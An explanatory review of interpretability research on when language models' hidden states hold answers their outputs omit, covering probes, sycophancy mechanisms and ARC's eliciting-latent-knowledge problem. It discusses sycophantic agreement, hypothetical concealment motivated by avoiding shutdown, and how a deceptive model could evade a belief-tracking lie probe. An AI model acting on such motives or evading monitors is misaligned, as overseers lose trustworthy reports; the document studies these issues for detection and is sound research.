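A later part of the network may override a right answer that was present earlier. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite work by Halawi and others that found the true answer in the hidden states at some layers even though the final answer was false. Researchers often look for such cases with a logit lens, which applies the model's readout to a middle layer as if no further layers followed. The tuned lens refines this by first adjusting for the difference between that layer and the last one. Later layers also add information from elsewhere in the prompt, so a correct answer in the middle layers doesn't mean that the model reached a conclusion and then decided to hide it.

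Karim and colleagues looked for the responsible components by copying activations between pairs of runs. The prompts in each pair had the same keys and values and differed only in their filler, which led the model to answer correctly in one run and wrongly in the other. They measured how far each copy moved the failing run towards the successful one:

restoration = (*m*_patched − *m*_failing) / (*m*_successful − *m*_failing)

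*m* is the correct value's score minus its main competitor's score. Copying the output of the attention heads in a single late layer restored up to 18% of the difference in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Copying its output in the last layer made the result worse in Qwen (−20%) and Gemma (−19%) but slightly better in Llama (+7%).

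The researchers conclude that late feed-forward parts corrupt the answer, but their numbers don't fit that conclusion well. If the feed-forward part had corrupted the answer in the failing run, replacing its output with the output from the successful run should have helped. The results for individual attention heads are clearer. Disabling one head in Gemma's last layer raised the correct value's score relative to its competitor, and disabling another head three layers earlier had the opposite effect. At least one late component therefore lowered the correct value's relative score, while another countered the influence of the most recent value.

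A model could fail a two-step question because it runs its layers in a fixed order. To say in which country the composer of *The Magic Flute* was born, it has to get from the opera to Mozart and from Mozart to Austria. If it identifies Mozart only in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied his birthplace may already have run. A probe would then find "Mozart" in the hidden state, but the model might name a different country. Writing out the first step should help, because the model then processes the word "Mozart" from its first layer onwards.

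If the model answers both steps correctly when asked separately, this shows only that it has the two facts. To argue that it concealed the combined answer, someone would first have to show that it had combined them.

### Recognising an answer the model never gives

A model can fail to give an answer that a probe identifies as correct even when the question is simple trivia, without a long prompt or a second reasoning step. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models. On average, all 1,000 were wrong for 56% of the questions. The researchers then added the correct answer from the dataset by hand and scored it alongside the others. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 attempts.

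A stricter count included only questions where the model never produced the correct answer in any wording and gave the dataset's version a probability below 1%. These still made up 7.2% of questions. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers probably had a lower probability than that.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B scored the possible answers as follows:

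| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them gets three pairs right, a score of 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer is correct scores 0.625, and the probe scores 1.

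Although the probe ranked the answers perfectly, it gave even the top one a score below one half, so with the usual cut-off it would have labelled every answer false. "Volvo" beat "BMW Group" by only 0.015. This shows that Gemma had some information in favour of Volvo, but not that it was confident in the answer.

Ranking answers is easier than generating them. To generate "Volvo Buses", the model has to produce the answer from the question alone, and the answer's first token competes with the first token of every other possible answer. If "BMW" is far more likely, the model may never reach the part of the answer that it could have recognised. To rank answers, the model only has to compare the ones that the researchers supply. Each hidden state then reflects both the question and the candidate, so the words "Volvo Buses" can help the model retrieve relevant facts, such as that the company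 makes buses. People, too, can recognise a name that they couldn't recall, and Gekhman and colleagues compare the models' failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The number of wrong candidates matters too. With five, a random score would put the right answer first one time in six, while with a hundred it almost never would. Reporting the result for random scores would therefore make the 9% figure easier to interpret. However, the probe is unlikely to have simply given high scores to answers that the model produces readily. Its correct examples in training were the model's own most probable answers, and a probe that had learned to score answers this way would have ranked the missing answers low.

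The missing answers also limited accuracy. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the candidate with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. The same method would have reached 32.0% if the missing answers had been among the candidates. A developer who wanted an accurate model would have wanted those answers included, and so would users.

Gekhman and colleagues also point out that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. This applies to truth probes in general, since a probe may label a model's statement false because the hidden state reflects uncertainty or because the statement conflicts with some other fact. Before concluding that a model withheld the truth, researchers have to show that it had a true answer to give.

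### Whether a motive could block the answer

A routing failure and a motive can occur together. If a model had a goal of concealing something, it would presumably keep the information in its hidden states from reaching its output. To an observer, that would also look like an answer that is present but unused.

Models can evidently retrieve a fact and withhold it. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite studies in which researchers told a model to keep a fact secret, then recovered the fact from its middle layers with a lens. The model was following an instruction, so its motive was not misaligned. But the studies show that finding a retrieved fact missing from the output does not by itself rule out a motive for withholding it.

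Researchers could separate some of the cases by deleting information about which answer is true from the model's hidden states. A model that picks a false answer because it is false relies on that information, so without it the model should sometimes give the right answer by accident. In the yes-or-no example, a model that always answered with the opposite of the truth would go from 0% to about 50% correct. If the model was not using the information, its answers should stay the same. The researchers would have to delete the information from every layer where the model might use it. They would also need to compare the results with those of random deletions, as Elazar and colleagues did.

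This test would miss a model that conceals a subject by always giving the same reply, such as "I don't know", because that reply doesn't depend on the truth either. For such cases, researchers would need to find out what blocks the information. The block depended on the length and content of the filler in the experiments by Karim and colleagues, and on the state of training and the readout's learning rate in those by He and colleagues. If a goal were responsible, the block should instead depend on the consequences of answering, such as whether the person asking could use the answer to shut the model down.

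An experiment could change only those consequences and keep the question, the length of the prompt and the amount of distracting text the same. If the model gave the answer in one version but not in the other, the researchers could copy the hidden states that represent the consequences from one run to the other. They would have evidence of a motive if this made the answer appear or disappear, and if the same copied states had the same effect on other subjects where the goal was at stake but not on unrelated trivia. Restoring the answer itself, by copying it in or by a little fine-tuning, would be much less informative, since it might work equally well on a model that had lost the answer and on one that was hiding it.

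Even a block that depends on consequences could come from an instruction or a persona. For example, a model playing a loyal employee might refuse to tell a competitor what it tells a colleague. The researchers would therefore also have to check that the block remains when neither the prompt nor the model's intended training calls for it.

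## Prompts that change which task the model is doing

If a user says it is opposite day and then asks whether the Earth is larger than the sun, the appropriate answer is "yes". A truth probe may well mark that answer false. Someone who saw only the question, the answer and the probe's score would find a gap between the model's knowledge and its output, but the opposite-day message fully explains it.

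Task reframing is a change in the prompt that alters what counts as a correct or fitting answer. It often overlaps with playing a persona, but it doesn't require a character. The prompt may contain an instruction to answer falsely, a game or a piece of fiction, or worked examples with wrong answers. The format of a question can also make it test something other than knowledge of the fact.

### Instructions to answer falsely

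Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had seven models judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". A neutral prompt simply asked for "True" or "False". A deceptive prompt told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and must assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the percentage of answers that matched the truth was:

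| Model | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0 | 92.2 |

The researchers conclude that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions, but only the first two did so reliably, and Mistral mostly ignored the instruction. Some models that answer falsely after such a prompt are therefore probably following the instruction, while others may be making an ordinary error.

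For the two obedient models, Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token before the answer to predict which word the model had been told to give. The probes did best at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the word, though they say their probes can't prove this. The inference is weaker than it looks because they trained a separate probe for each prompt. A model that always obeys outputs "False" exactly when the statement is true, so a probe that predicts the reply and a probe that detects the truth would rely on the same information with the labels swapped.

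They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, few of them active at once. On statements about cities, Llama's features under the deceptive prompt diverged most sharply from those under the truthful prompt around layers 10 to 15. The features under the neutral and truthful prompts stayed close together. The instruction evidently affects processing well before the readout, as we would expect if the model had taken on a different task.

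### A probe on opposite day

Keeping one probe fixed and changing only the prompt is more informative. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question with each answer in turn and recorded its hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the general questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the other 10% for testing.

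They summarise the results with a margin score. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, *a*⁺ is the factual answer and *a*⁻ is the non-factual one, then

margin = Σ [φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁺) − φ(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose, for instance, that "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2 on the question about sound. That question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores swap after some conversation, it subtracts 5. A change that raises both scores equally has no effect, so a negative margin means that the probe now ranks the false answers above the true ones.

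In the opposite-day prompt, the user asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model's scripted reply is that today is not opposite day. The prompt then gives two examples, in which the model says that all of the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

After the user's announcement and the model's reply, the probe separated true answers from false ones much less clearly. After the examples, the margin between them turned negative, and a direction trained to separate ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same reversals in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

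This probe reversed along with the output, so it would not have shown a gap between them. The researchers think it plausible that the probe had learned which answer the model treats as the right thing to say. In ordinary conversation this is usually the factual answer, because later training encourages models to answer factually. The reversal does not show that Gemma had come to believe the Earth is larger than the sun.

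To find a direction that still tracks the truth under the opposite-day prompt, they trained a new probe on the same questions with and without that prompt, labelling every answer by whether it was true. This probe does contradict the model's output when the prompt is present. So the same harmless behaviour can produce a gap between probe and output, depending on which probe is used.

### Topics that flip during a conversation

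Lampinen and colleagues then used the more robust direction to follow two conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but the researchers replayed the scripts as though it had and added test questions at different points.

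The margin for general facts held roughly steady. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
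| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The probe and the answers reversed together in these conversations, so there was no gap between them that people would interpret as lying. A monitor using the probe would have missed the false answers, because the probe would have classified them as true. Agreement between the probe and the output is therefore not good evidence that the output is true, even if the probe still works on general facts.

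The margin changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using a script written by someone else. The change appeared in nearly all layers from about layer 24 onwards, where the probe first became reliable. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and very small in the 4-billion one, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of the conversation. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels, did no better, and after a long conversation it often scored below chance even on general facts.

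Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so the "factual" answers about consciousness are partly a matter of convention. The researchers chose the chakras conversation because its answers should be less ambiguous. They tested only a few conversations. They also measured the hidden states after the answer had appeared, so the main results don't show that the direction causes the answers.

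A separate experiment did change the answers. The researchers pushed the hidden states just before the answer along a direction that normally makes the model output "yes". This worked as usual after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made the model output "no" more often.

### Arguments and stories

In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious. The measured model took each side in turn, and after a few exchanges its factuality margin swung back and forth with the side it was taking. A lasting change of belief seems unlikely to reverse from one message to the next. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing.

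A change of role partly undid the shift in the chakras conversation too. The researchers added a message telling the model it had been under evaluation and asking it to report anything problematic in its replies, followed by a scripted self-criticism. The margin moved a long way back towards the true answers but stayed below zero.

Openly framed fiction had a much weaker effect in two further tests, where the user asked the model to write a story. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and shares the tested model's name, changed it somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did. The model wrote the stories as a novelist would, whereas in the conversations it had made the claims as itself.

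The comparison suggests that false content alone is not enough to reverse the probe. It isn't perfectly clean, because the stories also differed from the conversations in format, and each story came in a single reply, while the claims in the conversations built up over several turns.

### Why historical role-play gave a different result

These reversals seem to conflict with the finding by Sturgeon and colleagues that models can play Darwin while their truth representations barely change. The experiments differed in at least four ways:

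| | Historical role-play | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Claims that people of an earlier era accepted | The model's consciousness, chakras |
| Probe training | Plain statements outside any chat | Answers to questions in a chat, some on opposite day |
| Token read | End of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
| Context | A system prompt or up to 32 short questions and answers | Several turns in which the model takes a position |

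*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gave three models short system prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models included Llama 3.3 70B, which Sturgeon and colleagues used, and Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues used. The study placed true and false answers in the model's own turn, after the persona prompt. The probe, whose training data included forced false answers, still generally ranked the true answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.976 for Llama and at least 0.900 for every model.

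Gemma's representations therefore don't always reverse when it plays someone who is wrong, and reading the model's own turn doesn't produce a reversal by itself. The most likely remaining explanations are the topic and the conversation. The topic probably matters, since questions about a model's own nature have less settled answers than questions about the shape of the Earth. The length of the conversation can't fully explain the reversals, because in the two-sided argument the margin changed direction with each new speaker.

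The most plausible difference is that the model in the conversations had already asserted the claims. A system prompt that describes Darwin contains no statements by him about the aether, and the short questions and answers in Sturgeon and colleagues' other condition were about his life. To test this, researchers could have the model, playing Darwin, defend the existence of the aether over several turns, then score the same statements with both kinds of probe.

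The *1984* example also shows that a fictional setting can change the task even when the question doesn't mention the fiction. von Klinski and colleagues asked the Party member persona whether British law permits only one political party. "Yes" is correct in the novel, though it is false of real Britain. The fictional personas were consistently the hardest for their probe in both the Llama and Gemma models.

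### Examples with wrong answers

The buggy code that led Codex to write more bugs was a prompt that changed which task the model was doing. The user presumably still wanted working code, so Codex had inferred the wrong task.

von Klinski and colleagues removed that ambiguity. Their prompts contained questions with wrong answers, together with a scoring rule that rewarded false answers. The model was then more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. In this setting the false answer is the one the prompt calls for, so it would not count as misaligned under the Codex definition.

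These prompts test whether existing probes confuse truth with probability. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements still ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982. A probe trained by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest scored 0.399, which is worse than chance, and would have labelled many of the false answers honest. A probe trained on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie scored 0.720.

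Giving false answers because a prompt awards points for them isn't divergent motivation, though it can be mistaken for it. The model is, in a sense, pursuing a reward, but the person who wrote the prompt supplied that reward, and it disappears with the prompt.

### Questions that test something else

A query can change the task without containing anything false. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is", or ask the model which word would be the best continuation. To answer, the model must understand a question about language and report a judgment, so a model that handles subject-verb agreement perfectly might still answer incorrectly.

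*Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites Hu and Levy (2023), who found discrepancies between a model's next-word probabilities and the probabilities it gave when a prompt asked something like "What is the best next word?" Both methods use the model's output, so two queries can contradict each other even when no probe is involved.

Zhao and colleagues studied word meaning in three older kinds of model, BERT, GPT-2 and T5. One test asked whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences. When queried, the models scored between 49% and 53%, about what guessing would give, while probes scored between 58% and 65%. On analogies with four options, BERT-base scored 25% when queried, the chance rate, and 51% with a probe.

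BERT had no training in answering questions, so it may not have treated the prompt as one. Its chance-level scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it was failing to express what it knew. Training T5 on instructions, including this test of word meaning, helped. The resulting model, Flan-T5-large, scored 59% when queried, compared with 50% for the original, and the probe's lead over querying shrank from 15 points to 9.

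Current chatbots understand such questions far better, but an experimenter who finds a gap with an unusual format should still try asking another way before looking for a cause inside the model.

### Where a user's opinion enters

Users also change the task without meaning to. A person who writes "I believe the answer is B" may want the model to check the answer, agree with it, or take it as a hint. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it gives up accuracy to agree with the user.

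Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a user's incorrect opinion to multiple-choice questions and gave them to seven models of about 7 billion parameters. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. It made almost no difference whether users called themselves beginners or experts, but wording the opinion as "I believe" rather than "they believe" raised agreement by an average of 13.6%.

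To see where the user's opinion took effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and rescaled the scores so that the least favoured option was 0 and the most favoured was 1. Without an opinion, the scores began to favour the correct answer around layers 16 to 19. With one, they shifted towards the user's answer in those same layers and never strongly favoured the correct one. "Override" is therefore slightly misleading, because the lens did not show a strong preference for the correct answer that later layers reversed.

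In the run with the opinion, they also replaced a hidden state with the matching one from the run without it, which they report lowered Llama's agreement by 36%. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last, where the hidden state already contains a nearly finished answer, so the result provides little evidence about where the opinion first had an effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a control to locate the effect of a user's opinion more precisely. They used science questions that the model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. In a third version, without an opinion, they swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The model's answer then changes from D to B, for example, because B is now correct. Any change from the original version that appears in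 the opinion version but not in the swapped version must come from the opinion.

They copied hidden states at the last token from the plain run into the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how much each copy restored the original letter. In the swapped version, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. In the opinion version, the effect began around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token about five layers before the answer did.

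A small number of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads but not the correct answer. Disabling the heads removed most of Llama's agreement with the user and barely affected its accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the answer without naming it, for instance as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of "hydrogen", so they were evidently not just copying a word.

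The later heads that retrieve answers then fetched the user's answer instead of the correct one. A probe may show that the model can recognise the right answer, but that doesn't mean the model retrieved it when it agreed with the user. In these cases, Chen and colleagues found little sign of that retrieval in the heads they probed.

The result was different when the user just wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only 4 of the 10 most important early heads were the same as before. Several heads specific to this case strongly encoded the original correct answer, which suggests that they were suppressing it. This looks more like a model withholding the truth. However, the correct answer was already in the conversation as the model's own first reply, and the user's doubt is a weak reason to try a different one.

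All of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also selected questions on which the model gave in, so their results explain how sycophancy works but don't measure how often it occurs.

### Evidence or approval

A model that defers to a user's opinion may have mistaken the task, treating the opinion as information it is supposed to use, like a document in the prompt. Training on raters' approval could also have given the model a preference for agreeing, since raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user. That preference might be a fixed habit or a goal the model pursues when approval is available.

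These explanations predict the same thing when there is no opinion, or when the opinion is about something unrelated. The model should then give the true answer. This separates all of them from a hidden goal that has nothing to do with the user's views, which should produce the false answer anyway. To tell them apart from one another, an experimenter has to keep the opinion and make it irrelevant in some other way:

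| Change to the prompt | Opinion treated as evidence | Habit of agreeing | Goal of winning approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion, or an unrelated one | True answer | True answer | True answer |
| The user chose the option by rolling a die | True answer | Agrees | Agrees if it seems welcome |
| The user will never see the reply | Agrees as often | Agrees as often | Agrees less often |
| A reliable source makes the claim instead | Agrees more often | Agrees less often | Agrees less often |

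*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested the last two rows on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt combined a question the model answered correctly with a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models followed experts, reference works and tool results far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more when its stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

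To test for approval-seeking, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's opinion had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see their answers.

These results favour the evidence explanation, but not completely. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which fits the smaller effect of "they believe" in Wang and colleagues' tests. A habit of agreeing with users could explain that difference. A model that earned high ratings by accepting raters' corrections could also learn to accept corrections from anyone, and it would then look as if it gave too much weight to evidence.

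Wang and colleagues tested Pythia, OPT and Falcon, which had learned only to predict text. Opinions in the prompt swayed these models too, so the behaviour doesn't require training for approval. But weak models that don't know the answer may just repeat the answer letter they read in the prompt.

The two kinds of deference have partly shared and partly distinct mechanisms inside the model. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal made it less sycophantic, and did the same for Qwen2.5 7B. Removing them also made the models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, including claims that would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers searched again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with new examples.

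Larger models that resist users' suggestions can also ignore good advice. On a mixture of helpful and misleading suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For reliable sources, the figures were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 was less sycophantic but ignored most of the good advice.

One weakness of the test with the private grader is that, in both versions, the researchers told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. A model with the goal of gaining approval might have inferred that agreeing would not earn any. Leaving out the statement about scoring would make the test more likely to reveal such a goal.

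## The human simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge

When a probe and a model's output disagree, the probe may be at fault. If it has learned to detect what people believe instead of what the model represents as true, it will contradict the output whenever the output differs from what people believe, even when the output is correct.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. They asked how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but its users cannot observe. The facts were mundane, such as whether a camera shows what is really in a room, and the researchers didn't need to settle whether the model was lying.

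### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It watches a room through a camera and operates many security devices, often in combinations too complicated for people to follow. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system uses that second model to search for actions whose predicted video would look good to people.

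Some actions, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, would produce a video that looks good even though the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the swap or the tampering. Its computation must therefore contain information about what happened, even though nobody can see it on camera.

To extract that information, engineers could train a reporter, an additional component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about what the predictor knows, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as those in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes that people can't judge.

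### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, then computes probabilities for all the others, including the rest of the video.

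People use a net with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and gives the matching answer. A human simulator is a reporter that takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and outputs what a person who had seen them would believe.

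For a scene *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the answer that the predictor's knowledge supports and *b*(*x*) the answer that a person would believe. The training labels come from people, so they equal *b*(*x*). If the training loss is the share of answers that differ from the labels, then

loss of the direct translator = share of scenes where *t*(*x*) ≠ *b*(*x*)

loss of the human simulator = 0

If people label every training scene correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both have a loss of 0. Training loss then doesn't favor either reporter, so the result depends on which one the learning algorithm finds more easily. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 scenes, the direct translator is penalized on those 100 scenes, while the human simulator avoids the penalty by reproducing the mistakes.

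Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful about dealing with labelling errors. Engineers could penalise an answer only when people were confident that another was better, train a second AI to point out how a label might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that had most influence on the reporter. They worried more that an honest reporter and one that simulates a human would still score equally well when every label is correct.

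Labels from better-informed people rule out some human simulators, but not all of them. Suppose people could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the person operating the vault exploits number 9 and labels the scene. An observer who thought only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 would notice nothing wrong, so a reporter that copied ordinary observers would contradict the label. A reporter that simulated a very thorough person, who checks all 100, would match the label, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

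### A truth probe as a very small reporter

A supervised truth probe is a reporter that does very little computation of its own. Researchers train it on statements that people have already labelled. Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements, for which truth and human belief coincide, so the labels fit both equally well. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) likewise warns that a probe may pick up how widely people hold a belief, or the likely beliefs of someone mentioned in the text.

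Another invented hidden state with two numbers shows how this could happen. The first number, *t*, is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second depends on *b*, which is 1 if people believe the statement and −1 if they don't, and the model represents it three times as strongly:

*h* = (*t*, 3*b*)

On uncontroversial statements *t* = *b*, so true ones have the hidden state (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3). A probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one has the direction (1, 3), and it classifies all of these statements correctly. A true statement that people disbelieve has the hidden state (1, −3), and its score is

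1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8

The probe labels it false, although the first number records the truth perfectly. If the model instead represented truth three times as strongly as belief, the score would be +8 and the probe would be right. The training labels are the same in both cases, so researchers can't use them to determine which kind of probe they have.

### Cases where truth and belief differ

An invented port illustrates the consequences. The model in this example has learned from inspection records, which few residents have read. The table compares a perfect probe for truth with a perfect probe for what residents believe.

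| Statement | In fact | Residents believe | Model says | Truth-tracking probe | Belief-tracking probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse is on the north pier | true | true | true | true | true |
| The harbour freezes every winter | false | false | true | false | false |
| The sea wall is crumbling from the inside | true | false | true | true | false |
| The tap water is safe to drink | false | true | true | false | true |
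| The old mine is leaking gas | true | false | false | true | false |
| The harbourmaster sank the ferry | false | true | false | false | true |

The belief-tracking probe would flag the model as lying when it warns residents about the sea wall and when it correctly clears the harbourmaster. It would also miss the model's false statements about the tap water and the mine, because residents hold the same mistaken beliefs. A model with the goal of deceiving residents could evade the probe by repeating their mistaken beliefs.

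An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. If people are wrong about 2 of every 100 test statements, the probe that tracks human beliefs scores 98% against correct labels. If the researchers make the same mistakes in their labels, it scores 100%.

TruthfulQA labels popular misconceptions as false, so a probe that fits its labels can't simply be tracking popular opinion. It could still be tracking the beliefs of well-informed people, such as those who wrote the labels. To distinguish those beliefs from the model's own knowledge, researchers would need statements about which the model is right and well-informed people are wrong.

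### Whether a linear probe could find human beliefs

Unlike the human simulator in the ARC report, a linear probe can't carry out a person's reasoning itself, because it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. It can detect human beliefs only if the model has already computed them and represents them linearly.

Christiano and colleagues discuss in an appendix how a reporter might reuse the predictor's existing model of people. They leave this out of the main argument because a reporter that models people by itself is a harder and more general problem. A linear probe can't model people by itself, so the problem arises only if the probe reuses the predictor's model.

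Reuse seems fairly likely in a language model, because a model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what people would say about a claim. The SmartVault's predictor might have little need to represent human opinion. Collin Burns, who co-developed contrast-consistent search, guessed in 2022 that the truth-like features in that year's models might correspond only to what a human would say is true.

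Experiments give the worry some support. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a fixed probe's readings can shift with what a conversation partner asserts. But the role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model can represent someone's beliefs without a truth probe reading them.

The risk also depends on how simply the model represents truth. If one direction encodes truth, reading it is no harder than reading human belief, and the probe has a good chance of finding it. But Christiano and colleagues think even a single neuron that appeared to encode "there is a diamond" might really encode "a human thinks there is a diamond". Researchers might be able to rule this out by examining the neuron's connections to other neurons.

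The worst case for a linear probe is a model whose knowledge of hard questions is spread across its hidden state in a complicated way, while human opinion is easy to read from that state. The probe could then report what people believe but not what the model knows. A simple probe can't simulate people on its own, but its simplicity doesn't ensure that it finds the truth.

### Burns's proposal

Burns hoped to avoid human labels, and with them the advantage that labelling errors give to a human simulator. Contrast-consistent search writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that a probe gives to the two versions being true, the method looks for a probe with a low value of

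(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second term stops the probe from outputting one half for every input.

Human beliefs meet these conditions too, because someone who believes a bridge is safe usually doesn't believe it is unsafe. A probe that gives those two claims 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025 whether it tracks truth or opinion. *Truth-value judgment in language models* cites a more general proof that for any probe found this way, there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss.

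Burns acknowledged that his results didn't show how to separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, but he proposed a way to do it for future models that know more than people. He expected such a model to represent only a few features that behave like truth, because few would often help it predict text. The answers to "is this true?" and "would a human think this is true?" often help, while the answer to "would Bill Gates think this is true?" rarely does. Researchers could find one such feature, then search for others uncorrelated with it until they had a short list.

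They would choose from the list by asking questions that the model could answer but no human could. For example, they could ask whether two proteins bind to each other when nobody has tested it. A feature that represents human opinion should give a probability of about one half, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1.

One critic objected that simulated people could be confident and wrong. This is especially likely when people think they have all the relevant evidence, as the SmartVault's owners do when they watch a clear video of a diamond. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The critic agreed that this might work.

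His reply seems right about simulated humans who know the limits of their knowledge. It is less convincing if the feature represents what people would say, since people often give confident answers to questions they know little about. A feature that yields confident predictions might also track something else, such as how scientific a statement sounds.

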